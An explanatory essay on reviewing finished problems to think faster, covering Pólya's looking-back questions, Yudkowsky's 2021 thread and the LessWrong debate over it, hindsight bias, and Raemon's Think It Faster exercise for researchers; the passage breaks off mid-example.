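# "How could I have thought that faster?": reviewing solved problems as a practice for researchers

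## Pólya's advice to look back at a finished solution (1945)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, asks himself "How could I have thought that faster?" when a chain of thought has taken him a long time. He goes back over the steps and looks for a shorter route to the same conclusion. He described the habit in a Twitter exchange in 2021. The pseudonymous mesaoptimizer (2024) copied the exchange to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, under the title *How could I have thought that faster?*, and many more people read it there.

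Mathematics teachers had been giving related advice for decades. Its best-known source is George Pólya (1887–1985), a Hungarian-born mathematician who taught in Zürich and later at Stanford. As a student, he accepted that the solutions he saw in lectures were correct, but kept wondering how anyone could have invented them and how he could invent such things himself. In *How to Solve It*, Pólya (1945) gave students and teachers what he had worked out since. The book is about heuristic, an old name for the study of how people solve problems, and has sold over a million copies.

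### The four phases

Pólya divides work on a problem into four phases. First, the solver has to understand what is unknown, what is given, and what condition connects the two. Second, the solver makes a plan, often starting from a related problem they have seen before. Third, they carry out the plan and check each step. The fourth phase is looking back, in which the solver re-examines the finished solution and how they reached it.

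Pólya knew that real problem solving is messier than this. He mentions students who hit on a bright idea and skip straight to the answer. Rott (2022), in *Pólya's influence on (my) research*, reads the phases as guidance for people who want to get better at solving problems, and thinks Pólya kept them in a tidy order to avoid discouraging readers.

The fourth phase, looking back, is the easiest to skip. Pólya complains that even fairly good students write down the answer neatly and shut their books. In *Looking back on Pólya's teaching of problem solving*, Stacey (2022) says much the same about the young pupils she worked with in Australia. Pólya's remedy is a short set of questions.

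| Question | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| Can you check the result? | Catching errors, preferably with a quick test that does not repeat the whole argument |
| Can you check the argument? | Going back to the weak points, since anyone who repeats every step in the same order is likely to stumble in the same place |
| Can you derive the result differently? | Gaining conviction from a second proof, much as people like to touch an object after seeing it |
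| Can you see it at a glance? | Replacing a long, heavy argument with a short and intuitive one |
| Can you use the result, or the method, for some other problem? | Finding how problems connect, and getting more out of the effort already spent |

Pólya's running example is the diagonal of a box with edges a, b and c. The students apply Pythagoras's theorem twice and get √(a² + b² + c²). The teacher then asks questions that test the formula. Does it use all three edges? Does it stay the same when a and b trade places, as it should, since length and width play the same part in the problem? When c shrinks to 0 and the box becomes a flat rectangle, does the formula give the rectangle's diagonal? If every edge grows twelvefold, does the diagonal too? The answer is yes each time. Pólya thinks these tests catch mistakes and also tie the formula to other things the student knows, which makes it easier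 to remember. The student can also try the same tests on the next formula.

For the last question, Pólya puts a flagpole in the middle of a flat roof, 21 yards by 16. Four equal cables run from a point 6 yards up the pole to the corners of the roof. Each cable is the diagonal of a box with edges 10.5, 8 and 6 yards, so its length is √210.25, or 14.5 yards. A student who has forgotten the formula but remembers the method can also find the length by drawing one right triangle flat on the roof and another standing on it.

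### A long solution and a short one

Pólya gives the question "Can you derive the result differently?" its own entry in the book's "Short Dictionary of Heuristic". He writes there that when a solution is long and involved, we naturally suspect that there is "some clearer and less ...". His example is a truncated cone, the shape of a bucket or a plain lampshade. The problem is to find the area S of its sloping side, given the radius R of its lower base, the radius r of its upper base, and its height h.

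One way is to restore the missing tip, find the area for the full cone, and subtract the tip's area. The sloping side of a cone has area π × radius × slant height, where the slant height is the distance along the surface from the rim to the point. Pólya gives no numbers, so this example uses R = 6, r = 3 and h = 4. The radius halves over 4 units of height, so the tip is another 4 units tall and the full cone is 8. The full cone has slant height √(6² + 8²) = 10 and area 60π. The tip has slant height √(3² + 4²) = 5 and area 15π. Subtracting gives 45π.

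The same calculation works in letters. Write l for the slant height of the truncated cone, which is √((R − r)² + h²). By similar triangles the full cone has slant height Rl/(R − r), and the tip has rl/(R − r). So

S = π(R² − r²)l/(R − r) = π(R + r)l = π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²).

The factor R − r cancels. It came in with the tip, and the tip was never part of the shape.

Pólya now studies this formula piece by piece and asks what each piece means as geometry:

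1. The square root is the slant height of the truncated cone.
2. The other part, π(R + r), is the average of the perimeters of the two bases.
3. It is also 2π × (R + r)/2, the perimeter of the circle halfway up, which he calls the mid-section.
4. The whole formula therefore reads: area = perimeter of mid-section × slant height.

In the example, the mid-section has radius 4.5 and perimeter 9π, and the slant height is 5, so the lateral area is 9π × 5 = 45π. The rule was not new. *Frustum of Cone to Find Lateral Area*, a page in a University of South Florida picture archive, reproduces an equivalent version from an 1899 school textbook. Pólya is interested in how a student who has only the long calculation could discover the rule.

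The area of a trapezoid is its middle-line times its altitude, which is the same rule with straight lines in place of circles. At this point, Pólya says, we see the result "almost at a glance" and feel close to a short, direct proof. He stops there, but we can finish the proof without restoring the cone's tip by cutting the sloping side into many narrow strips running from rim to rim. Each strip is nearly a flat trapezoid whose altitude is the slant height and whose middle-line is a small piece of the mid-section circle. The pieces add up to the whole circle, and the error vanishes as the strips get narrower.

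Pólya admits that this sort of recasting comes more easily to an experienced mathematician with an advanced problem than to a beginner with an elementary one. One reason is that people who know a lot are more at risk of using too much of it and building a needlessly complicated argument, so they have more to cut. They are also better at seeing the value of a small reinterpretation and at combining such small gains until the whole result looks different. But beginners write roundabout solutions too, and when they do, Pólya wants the teacher to show them, at least once or twice, where the result itself contained hints of a shorter solution.

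Pólya has no measurements to support this advice. In his preface, he claims only some experience solving problems and teaching mathematics.

### Shorter derivations and shorter searches

Pólya found the short solution by studying an answer he already had. He could recognize the square root as a slant height because the long calculation had already given him a formula containing it. Someone working on the truncated cone for the first time has no such formula to study.

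The solver has gained a shorter, simpler argument for a result that is already known, which doesn't automatically give him a quicker way to find an answer that is not yet known. A three-line proof may have come after a month of dead ends, and its author can't tell from the three lines alone which of those dead ends were avoidable.

Different searches can also lead to much the same derivation. Pólya describes two ways of helping a class find the diagonal of the box. In one, the teacher asks for a familiar problem with a similar unknown. The unknown is a length, and the students remember finding the side of a right triangle. In the other, the teacher asks for a simpler, flat version of the problem, and they think of the diagonal of a rectangle. Pólya remarks that the idea of the solution is essentially the same both times and only the approach differs. A class could well find the solution sooner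 by one approach than by the other, but would write down much the same argument.

His last question, whether the method would work on some other problem, links the two. A solver who has seen that the truncated cone is like a trapezoid can learn to look for a similar flat figure before calculating with a curved surface. That lesson comes too late to save time on the cone, but the solver may try it first on the next curved surface, which would shorten the search.

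Pólya works through such a case by finding the centre of gravity of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. He first slices a triangle into thin strips parallel to one side. The midpoints of the strips all lie on one line, so the centre of gravity must lie on that line. Repeating this for the other sides gives three lines, which meet at the answer. He does most of the hard thinking on the triangle, then copies the method point by point for the tetrahedron. He slices it into thin strips parallel to one edge, finds that their midpoints lie in a plane, and gets six such planes that meet in one point.

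Lessons of this sort can also overfit, a term from statistics, which means that they fit one past case and mislead in others. Suppose a student sees that the mid-section gives a shortcut to the surface of the truncated cone, concludes that it is the key to such shapes, and tries to get the volume by multiplying the area of the mid-section by the height. With the same numbers, that gives 20.25π × 4 = 81π. The correct volume is 84π, which the student could have found by the slower method of subtracting the tip from the full cone (96π − 12π).

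Pólya leaves the solver to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to the one where a question helped before. He also warns against lessons that are too narrow. A teacher who asks "Could you apply the theorem of Pythagoras?" may help the class solve the box problem, but the hint teaches the students nothing they could use on a different problem.

### Looking back at the search

Pólya sometimes asks about the search for a solution as well, although his truncated cone example makes the fourth phase look like a matter of polishing proofs. In the dictionary entry on the future mathematician, he calls looking back the most important part of the work and suggests thinking over, among other things, "what hampered him and what helped him finally".

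Pólya (1962) went further in *Mathematical Discovery*, telling readers that the best time to think about methods may be just after finishing a problem, while the experience is fresh. They might ask, "What could I have done better?" If they missed some point, they might ask which piece of knowledge or attitude of mind would have let them see it, and whether there is a trick worth keeping for the next time. This is the passage in the two books closest to Yudkowsky's question, although Pólya asks how the work could have gone better and doesn't mention speed. He is still asking about the search, and a reader could acquire the missing knowledge or attitude before the next problem.

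Psychologists now call this kind of practice metacognition, which means observing and directing one's own thinking. According to Rott, the psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the 1970s and referred to Pólya when he did.

### Did Yudkowsky get the idea from Pólya?

Neither Yudkowsky's thread nor the comments on mesaoptimizer's LessWrong repost mention Pólya. In the thread, Yudkowsky says he began the practice consciously as a child and named it after a Kabbalistic idea about teleportation.

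Pólya may have influenced Yudkowsky indirectly. On LessWrong, *Problem Solving via Polya* lists many of Pólya's questions, and AI researchers were familiar with them long before that. Rott quotes Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, who wrote in 1981 that everyone in AI who worked anywhere near problem solving knew about Pólya, though nobody had seriously built on him. Yudkowsky had therefore probably come across the name at some point. But this is not evidence that he took the habit from Pólya, and two people who work on hard problems could easily arrive at similar questions on their own.

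## Yudkowsky's question and the replies to it (2021–2024)

By 2021 Yudkowsky had a large following. He had helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, and had started LessWrong, where he published essays on how to reason well. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), though critical of him, credits him with two decades of influence on some of the world's most powerful people through blogging and fan fiction. So when he mentioned in passing that he had trained himself to think faster, readers took an interest.

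### The exchange with Sarah Constantin

The conversation grew out of an argument about self-examination. Yudkowsky posted what he called an annual reminder that people don't need to process their trauma or figure themselves out, and can "just go ahead and do the thing". Benquo, another LessWrong writer, replied that almost nobody seems to want to do that, even when they expect it to make them better off, and that it would be reasonable to find out why.

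Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and essayist, then brought up a piece of introspection she liked, which Malcolm Ocean had written in August 2021 about scheduling dates and later cancelling them. Ocean, who posts on LessWrong as MalcolmOcean, makes Intend, an app for planning each day around long-term goals. Yudkowsky was unimpressed. He wrote that if he had noticed himself doing anything like that, he would go back and "figure out which steps of thought were actually performing intrinsically necessary cognitive work", then retrain himself to perform only those steps "over the course of 30 seconds".

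Constantin answered that if Yudkowsky had done anything remotely like this, he was radically smarter or more able than her and everyone else who used slower introspective practices. She didn't know whether to be impressed or disbelieve him. He asked whether she constantly looked back and asked herself "How could I have thought that faster?" She said she had never asked that. The rest of the thread is his explanation.

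The thread dates from 5 October 2021. That date comes from the ID of the post mesaoptimizer links to, since Twitter encodes the time of posting in each post's ID.

As a child, Yudkowsky called the habit "Shortening the Way". A "rogue rabbi" had told him the origin of the phrase "Kwisatz Haderach", the title of the prophesied superhuman in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. The Hebrew original, *kefitzat ha-derekh*, refers to miraculously travelling a great distance in an instant.

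If Yudkowsky had been doing this since childhood, we would expect his earlier essays to mention it, and at least two discuss related ideas. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he argued that Einstein had reached general relativity on much less evidence than scientists normally demand, and that others could learn to use evidence more efficiently. In *The 5-Second Level* (2011), he told people who teach reasoning skills to concentrate on mental events that last five seconds or less, because longer skills are chains of these short ones. Neither essay gives a routine for reviewing a chain of thought after it is finished. Nicholas Kross, commenting in 2024, took the late appearance of the habit as a sign that Yudkowsky had not taught such techniques well enough for the community to consider that work done.

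### Three habits

Yudkowsky describes three habits in the thread, and they are easy to confuse. He asks "How could I have thought that faster?" only about long chains of thought. After a surprise, he asks a question about accuracy. Whoever summarized the post for LessWrong's list of the best posts of 2024 confused the two, writing that he asks the first question in both cases.

When a chain of thought seems to Yudkowsky to have taken a long time, he reviews it and asks, "How could I have arrived at the same destination by a shorter route?" He wants to list the steps that were necessary so that he can practise those and drop the rest.

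When reality surprises him, he asks what he could change about his model, or his way of thinking, that would have predicted the event better "without predicting a bunch of other things worse". The last condition guards against overfitting. He gives no example, but weather forecasts show how it works. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 similar days, and it rains on ten of them. On each wet day, the forecaster is surprised and wishes they had said 50%. A common scoring method counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, then squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a lower total is better. Saying 50% every day would cut the penalty for each wet day from 0.81 to 0.25, but it would raise the penalty for each dry day from 0.01 to 0.25. The total for the 100 days would rise from 9 to 25.

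Suppose that the barometer was low on 20 of those days, including all ten wet ones. A forecaster who says 50% on the 20 days and 0% on the others scores 5. Checking the barometer is the sort of change Yudkowsky has in mind, because it would have made the rain less surprising while making the other forecasts only a little worse overall. They get worse for the ten dry days with a low barometer, but slightly better for the other 80. Checking also takes a little extra time, so learning from surprises doesn't always make people faster.

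Yudkowsky's remaining habit is looking for ways to simplify proofs that other people come up with at MIRI workshops. He says that others usually invent a proof before he does, but that he is often the first to simplify one that feels too complicated to him. This is close to what Pólya did with the truncated cone. It produces a shorter derivation, but because someone else did the searching, Yudkowsky is in a poor position to say how that person could have found the proof sooner.

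### What "30 seconds" means

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what takes 30 seconds. Seth Herd thought it was the retraining, and objected that nobody could retrain themselves, in the usual sense of the word, that quickly. ChristianKl defended the idea of retraining in 30 seconds by pointing to *The 5-Second Level*. Someone who has found a bad step lasting five seconds can rehearse a better one six times in half a minute.

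HoVY thought Yudkowsky's 30 seconds referred to how quickly he could get through an equivalent problem after training, and that the training itself could take seconds, minutes or hours. HoVY admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

HoVY's reading seems more likely, because "over the course of 30 seconds" comes straight after "perform only those steps" and Yudkowsky was reacting to an introspective process he found too long. It is also easier to believe, just as it is easier to believe that someone spent months learning to solve a Rubik's cube in 30 seconds than that the learning itself took 30 seconds. But Yudkowsky never clarified this in the thread or joined the discussion on LessWrong.

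Yudkowsky was unsure whether the method would work for other people. He suspected that it needs "a fast perceptual view of minds as engines and thoughts as doing work", and that he was drawing on what he knew about the design of minds. He thought it might work only for him, but said he had become less sure about such things over time. If he had expected advanced AI to take longer, he would have told somebody to try the method for 30 years and see what happened.

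### The repost on LessWrong

mesaoptimizer made the repost on 11 March 2024 in order to preserve the thread, remarking that the habit seemed equivalent to a technique called Tuning Your Cognitive Strategies. The site's moderators curated the post, which means that they picked it out for wider attention. It reached 237 points and 32 comments.

LessWrong holds an annual review in which members vote on which old posts have lasted. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. After 363 people voted, the site chose 50 for its permanent collection, including the repost, which places it in roughly the top one percent of the year's posts. The vote shows that members valued the post, but it didn't test the habit. One commenter, Mo Putera, asked how anyone could test it with few resources.

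### Would the solver still have to search?

LGS made the objection that bears most directly on the word "faster". After proving a theorem or solving a contest problem, LGS always asks what the key trick was and how to simplify the proof. This review yields a lesson, but it doesn't reveal a faster way to find the solution, even in hindsight. LGS would still have to try many approaches if given the same problem with no memory of the answer.

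RobertM replied that these are different things, and that getting to the right answer faster next time is obviously useful. That is true, but LGS's point was that the review doesn't make solvers faster next time. quetzal_rainbow had a better answer. Some of what a solver learns is facts that nobody could know before running into the problem. The solver can set those aside and ask how someone with the same information but a better way of making decisions would have handled it.

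An example from programming shows the difference. A program used to work, and one of the last 1,000 changes broke it. A programmer who tests the changes in order will need about 500 tests on average. Suppose they find that change 731 caused the fault. They could only have learned that number by searching, and it won't help them with the next fault. But they already knew enough at the start to use a faster method, which is to test the version halfway through the list, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. This takes about ten tests.

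But LGS is right about many problems in mathematics. If there was no better order to try things in, or the solver can't see one even afterwards, the answer to Yudkowsky's question is that the search needed the time it took.

### Too vague or too ordinary

CstineSublime asked to see an annotated account of somebody distilling a habit down to its necessary steps, but nobody in the discussion provided one. Said Achmiz found the description too vague to tell what Yudkowsky was describing. Others thought they recognized the practice at once. lc had assumed that everybody did it, and Malentropic Gizmo called it necessary for competition mathematics.

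When Achmiz said that they had become a good programmer without ever doing anything that sounded like it, lc gave an example:

1. A task that feels as if it should take three hours takes six.
2. The programmer thinks about what went wrong. Perhaps they should have tested one function before building a whole system around it.
3. They turn this into a larger lesson, such as writing small test programs where these are cheap, rather than writing 2,500 new lines and debugging them all in one pass.
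4. They apply the lesson from then on.

Achmiz had two complaints about this. The first was that when a task takes longer than it feels like it should, the feeling is usually wrong, and the extra three hours need not be due to a mistake in the work. The second was that the rest of lc's list is just learning from mistakes, which seemed to Achmiz unrelated to retraining oneself to perform certain steps in 30 seconds.

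The first complaint also applies to Yudkowsky, who relies on an intuition that a thought took too long. Someone with poor intuitions would spend their time reviewing work that was never slow. The second fairly describes lc's example, but I expect that in most useful cases, as in that one, the reviewer can name a particular decision and a better one. The habit is not universal. Constantin had never asked the question, and Jacob G-W pointed out that people can also improve just by doing a thing a lot.

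The dates were also a poor example because a person who keeps making dates and cancelling them may already know what the sensible decision is, and then has no superfluous steps of reasoning to remove. LGS suspected that Yudkowsky assumed the problem was trivial because he didn't sympathize with it, and noted that Yudkowsky has admitted he often can't make himself work, even on things he considers urgent. mesaoptimizer recommended that people first learn "parts work", a family of therapeutic methods that treat inner conflict as a disagreement between parts of the self. Matt Goldenberg, who coaches clients, instead teaches a mental tool first and turns to parts work when the client resists using the tool.

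### Shortcuts and hidden errors

DPiepgrass worried that people who train themselves to skip steps in their reasoning may be less likely to discover their mistakes, when a single mistake can invalidate the conclusion, as in mathematics. DPiepgrass thought that Yudkowsky's case for a very high risk of catastrophe from AI had this weakness, at least as he presented it, and that this was why it had failed to persuade some other experts. DPiepgrass had always worked slowly, rewriting code until it was elegant as well as correct, and believed that this had built intuitions that many faster programmers lacked.

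Nobody answered this comment. In Yudkowsky's defence, he proposes to keep every necessary step, and checking is often necessary. But a check looks useless whenever it finds nothing. Someone who reviews a single success will see that they could have reached the answer without the check and will be tempted to cut it, though the same check may catch an error one time in twenty. Pólya's order partly helps, since he has the solver check the result and the argument before looking for a shorter argument. But to judge whether a check is worth the time, the reviewer also has to consider the cases where it caught an error, and a review of one success doesn't include them.

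### Hindsight bias

Anyone who asks "How could I have thought that faster?" already knows the solution to the problem, and that knowledge distorts the review through hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. In one of his experiments, participants read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew about. Fischhoff listed four possible endings. He told one group nothing about the real ending, and told each of four other groups that a different one of the four had happened. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

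| Ending | Average estimate by people who knew no ending | Average estimate by people who believed this ending had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All the groups read the same facts, which can't have supported all four endings at once, yet the estimates in the last column add up to 170%. Fischhoff also asked participants to rate how relevant each fact was, and their ratings varied with the ending he had given them. In follow-up experiments, he gave people an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it, or as other people would without it. They still gave that ending too high a probability.

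Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar distortion in memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher estimate than they had.

Hindsight bias is a problem for someone reviewing a slow piece of thinking. They know which clue mattered, so it stands out from the others, and they may remember having half noticed it. Resolving to ignore the answer won't fully correct for this. Yudkowsky knew about the bias, since he had written an essay on it in 2007, but he didn't mention it in the thread.

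quetzal_rainbow quoted a story which helps to sort the good lessons from the bad. A gambler bets on 32 at roulette, and the ball lands on 23. "I should have bet 23," says the gambler, which would have taken magic powers. It would be more useful to say that they should have noticed that the bet loses money on average. On a European wheel, with 37 numbers, a winning number pays 35 times the stake, so the average loss is 1/37 of the stake, or about 2.7%. More useful still would be to list the occasions on which they could have noticed. Their partner had tried to explain expected value to them, they had felt guilty while sneaking out of the house, and they had suppressed a qualm just before betting. They should have paid attention on at least one of these occasions.

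One way to test such lessons is to imagine that the ball had landed on 32. The gambler would have won a lot of money, and the advice to bet on 23 would be absurd. But the bet on 32 would still have been bad, and a careful winner would draw the same conclusion about expected value as the loser.

The list of missed occasions is the most practical lesson, because the gambler can use it to decide when to stop next time, but it is also more prone to hindsight bias than the arithmetic. After losing, the gambler may remember the qualm as stronger than it was. They have also probably forgotten the qualms they felt before decisions that turned out well. If they feel uneasy before most decisions, good and bad, then the lesson "I should have listened to my qualm" would make many of their other decisions worse. As another improvement, Sherrinford suggested leaving out the words "I'm such a fool", in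 case the self-blame turns into a self-image.

Olli Järviniemi was more worried about the opposite error. People make a mistake, learn something new that exposes it, and conclude that they couldn't have known. They may cite hindsight bias as a reason for changing nothing. Järviniemi suspected that this is often a failure to learn disguised as humility, since people make poor use of the information they have. "There is not much I could have done better" may be true, but people should conclude it only after a review, and they use it as a reason to skip the review.

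Järviniemi therefore proposed a companion question, "How could I have thought that with less information?", which can lead to a different lesson. A doctor who makes a diagnosis within a minute of seeing a fifth test result has thought quickly, but could have made it days earlier if the first three results already ruled out everything else. The doctor should also ask whether the same three results would have been misleading for other patients, just as the forecaster has to count the dry days.

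### Emrik's reversal

Emrik, another commenter, thought both directions were worth trying but preferred to start from a good idea. After having an unusually good one, Emrik asks "which chains-of-thought was that faster than?" and looks for other places where it could replace slower thinking.

The argument is that good ideas are rare and bad thinking habits are common, so it is easier to start from a good idea one has just had and look for a habit it would improve than to start from a slow habit and come up with a good idea to fix it. Emrik added that the advice reverses in fields where good ideas are plentiful and bad habits are hard to find. People also tend to neglect looking for habits that a new idea could improve, because this prepares them for problems they don't have yet, while a slow piece of thinking they have just finished gives them a definite problem to solve.

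The programmer who has just learned to find a faulty change by halving the list could then ask where else they look through things one by one. They might be reading a long data file line by line to find the entry that crashes a program, when they could load half of it at a time. This is close to Pólya's last question, whether the method would work for some other problem, except that Emrik looks for problems the solver already handles, but slowly. It also avoids some of the trouble with hindsight, because the programmer doesn't have to judge what they could have foreseen earlier. They can try halving on the next data file and see whether it takes less time.

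## How Raemon turned the question into an exercise (2023–2024)

In December 2024 Raemon, a LessWrong developer who works mostly on the site's user interface, published *The “Think It Faster” Exercise*. It contains the kind of worked example that CstineSublime had asked for and a procedure for other people to follow. Raemon had once asked Yudkowsky for more detail about the habit, but Yudkowsky seemed to have been doing it for so long that he couldn't easily break it down, so Raemon had to find the steps himself.

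Raemon's interest in training came from AI alignment, research aimed at making AI systems reliably do what people want. An alignment researcher can work for years without learning whether their ideas are any good. In 2021 his colleague Oliver Habryka suggested that such researchers should first prove themselves in a field like physics or materials science, where they could tell whether they were thinking well. Many people replied that they couldn't spare months or years for this. Raemon wondered whether they could get some of the benefit from a short camp of physics puzzles. He recounts in *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (2023) that he then left the idea alone for two years, until friends criticized him for never having tried it.

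### Watching one thought lead to the next

Raemon had already been using another LessWrong writer's method, which he came across around 2018. In *Tuning Your Cognitive Strategies*, SquirrelInHell tells readers to watch how each thought leads to the next. In April 2023, after SquirrelInHell had died, Raemon copied the text to LessWrong because he didn't know how long the original website would last.

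People normally learn how to think from the results of what they do. A good result rewards the action, the thought behind the action, and very indirectly the mental habit that produced the thought. They can learn faster by feeling pleased with a good idea before they have acted on it. SquirrelInHell wants to go further and reward the habit itself, by reacting to the step between two thoughts, which the essay calls a "delta". The practice goes like this:

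1. Pick a small puzzle outside your own field that you expect to solve within a few minutes.
2. Instead of trying to solve it, watch where your thoughts go. Try to catch at least two in a row, which may be less than a second apart.
3. Ask which of the steps between thoughts did useful work.
4. Let yourself feel pleased about those, and don't try to force the others to change.

In one example, someone's mind goes blank, they notice, they think "my mind is blank", they feel despair, and their mind goes blank again. A person who spots this loop can let their mind wander to a related topic instead. A more useful step is to try negating a belief that seems suspicious. The person can reward that step even if the belief turns out to be true, because doubting it was sensible at the time.

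Mesaoptimizer thought Yudkowsky's habit was equivalent to SquirrelInHell's technique. Yudkowsky starts only after a long chain of thought is over, and tries to drop the unnecessary steps. SquirrelInHell warns readers against policing their thoughts, because people who try to fix their thinking as it happens stop being able to see how it works.

Rewarding a step without waiting for its result saves time, but it relies on the person's own sense of what a good step feels like. Someone who enjoys clever objections may reward every objection they think of, even those that never change a conclusion. SquirrelInHell partly addresses this by telling readers, once they are watching their thoughts in daily life, to keep a rough record of how well each kind of step has worked.

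### Three loops around a physics puzzle

Later in 2023 Raemon published *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, a plan for learning to think better through practice. A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, seeing how well it went and adjusting the next attempt. An archer has a very good one, because they see where each arrow lands within a second or two. Raemon thinks many important problems are hard mainly because their feedback is slow or unclear, and that people can learn to invent better feedback. His plan has five elements:

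1. Deliberate practice, which means repeated exercise at the edge of one's ability, with feedback, aimed at improving a particular skill. Raemon wants exercises from several fields, with clear answers.
2. Metacognition. After learning the answer, the solver thinks about what they could have done better.
3. Better exercises, which are closer to the solver's real goals but still show clearly whether they succeeded.
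4. Better feedback in real life, where problems are vaguer and take longer.
5. "Illegible goodness", Raemon's name for things that seem helpful though nobody can explain why.

Raemon started with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little mathematics. In a familiar puzzle of this sort, a boat carrying a rock floats in a small pool. If someone throws the rock into the water and it sinks, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? It falls, because the rock pushes aside its own weight of water while it is in the boat but only its own volume, a smaller amount, when it is on the bottom.

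In the innermost loop, the solver works on one puzzle for as long as they like, until they are 95% confident of the answer. They then look up the answer, consider how they could have solved the puzzle better, and choose another that they expect to learn from. They grade themselves partly on the answer but mainly on whether they learned something new about how to think. Someone who got the boat puzzle wrong might see that it would have helped to imagine an extreme case, such as a pebble as heavy as a car, which would push the boat far down into the water but take up almost no room on the bottom.

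The solver also runs a slower loop around this one, asking whether they are getting better at the puzzles. In the outermost loop, they ask whether they are getting better at their job and which other exercises might help with it. A solver could improve at physics puzzles for months without any effect on their work, and they would find this out only through the outermost loop.

Solvers can also check their results against the 95% target. Someone who is right 95% of the time will miss four or more puzzles out of 20 less than 2% of the time, so a solver who misses that many is probably stopping too soon. Raemon's training therefore has solvers learn what it takes to be right before they work on speed.

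Raemon hoped to eventually train research taste, a sense of which problems and approaches are promising, in fields new to the learner. He argued that alignment researchers badly need this because the most respected among them disagree even about what counts as progress. In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), he imagined experts from unrelated fields writing questions about what to do in a particular situation. Learners would try to answer by general reasoning, compare their answers with the experts', and see which of their intuitions held up across fields. He admitted that this would take a very long time and might not work.

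Raemon also admitted that deliberate practice is exhausting and used up the best hours of his day. When he started a practice club in November 2023, he wrote in *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club* that he felt "in the dark" about whether anything the members did was helping. One of his aims was to find out how far the method could be applied to alignment research.

### Can feedback help when nobody knows the question?

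In the comments on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, aysja argued that feedback loops suit engineering much better than early-stage science. A feedback loop needs a goal, a way to check how close one is, and a way to get closer. Engineers usually have all three, but a scientist in a new field may not know their goal yet and has to find the right question before anybody can check an answer.

aysja's example was Charles Darwin, who boarded the *Beagle* believing, like almost all naturalists then, that species were permanent. He did use feedback during the voyage, for instance by predicting what rock formations he would find before he arrived. But what feedback could have led him to the idea that species change, when he wasn't considering it? Physics puzzles seemed to aysja to be poor training for this, because somebody has already worked out the question.

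aysja also thought that feedback loops could do harm. Researchers in a young field may need to stay confused for years, while colleagues and funders want to see progress. If they demand clear feedback, they may replace a vague but important problem with the nearest one they can measure. aysja put alignment among the young fields, since researchers had no precise, agreed definitions of terms such as "agency" or "deception".

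Raemon replied that he was writing about how to train for research, and agreed that people shouldn't choose research problems because they give good feedback. He thought people were already doing this by drifting towards machine-learning projects with quick results. The main alternative was to follow one's curiosity for years and hope one had good taste. He wanted exercises that would improve those odds, and agreed that physics puzzles weren't good enough. He would consider the project a failure if he had nothing much better after six months.

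This is a fair answer to the worry about harm, since someone can practise on puzzles and still work on vague problems, but it is less convincing about Darwin. Raemon predicted that aysja and another critic, Adam Scholl, would come up with a feedback loop worth trying if they spent a day on it, but he didn't describe one himself. Scholl suspected that practice on easy, already solved problems mostly helps with other problems of that kind. He also offered evidence against his own view: Michael Faraday had excellent feedback from his experiments and excellent taste in new questions. But Faraday got that feedback from the phenomena he was investigating, not from practising on puzzles beforehand.

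### The Think It Faster exercise

Raemon recommends doing the exercise after any difficult piece of thinking, whether it was a puzzle or a long project at work. The person doing it:

1. Lists the steps they actually took, in order.
2. Lists the fewest steps they can imagine a far smarter mind taking. This list is allowed to feel like cheating.
3. Cuts or simplifies steps in the real list, and adds steps to the imaginary one until it no longer seems like magic. The two lists move towards each other.
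4. Asks which skills or principles would have made the shorter route possible, and at which moments they nearly took it.
5. Names coming tasks where those skills or principles apply.

Raemon suggests jotting down a few ideas for each step and repeating the steps several times. In step 4, a skill is something the person might have trained for 20 or 100 hours. Because that training is slow, he likes to turn skills into principles, his term for short instructions that people can remember and use straight away. For example, learning to see a screen as a newcomer would may take years, but anyone can ask, "What are the constraints?"

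Raemon's standard is that he probably took too long if he needed more than 15 minutes and one question to a large language model, such as ChatGPT. He finds that 15 minutes was sometimes possible. More often it wasn't, but aiming for it exposed wasted time. He reads Yudkowsky's 30 seconds as HoVY did, and chose 15 minutes as a less ambitious start. When a reader objected that the exercise's name overrated speed, Raemon said he didn't mean frantic thinking and had therefore considered "Think It Sooner", but had found it harder to say.

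A fixed standard of 15 minutes seems unfair to the mathematician in LGS's objection, whose search may have needed all the time it took. Raemon thinks people are almost always wrong when they say they couldn't have done better, but he asks which skills they could have trained beforehand rather than arguing with them. That question nearly always has an answer, but the skill may not be worth learning, so he also asks whether the skill will come up often in their life.

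| Method | What the person reviews | When | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning Your Cognitive Strategies | The step from one thought to the next | Within moments, before any result | Whether the step seems to do useful work |
| Feedbackloop-first Rationality | An exercise with a known answer, and the training as a whole | After each answer, and at longer intervals | A correct answer at 95% confidence, and above all a new lesson about thinking |
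| Think It Faster | A whole task that was slow or surprising | Afterwards, then again before similar tasks | The shortest route that doesn't need magic, ideally 15 minutes |

SquirrelInHell's method is the least exposed to hindsight bias, because the person judges a step before knowing where it leads. But this also means they can't use the result to correct a bad judgement. In the Think It Faster exercise they can, but with more hindsight bias.

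### Three days and 20 minutes

Raemon's main example is a glossary editor for LessWrong. An AI system picked out the jargon in a post and wrote definitions, and the post's author chose which to approve. Raemon wanted authors to be able to skim the terms but still see enough of each definition to judge it. The editor also had to be simple, show what tools it offered, and take up little space, since many authors wouldn't care about it.

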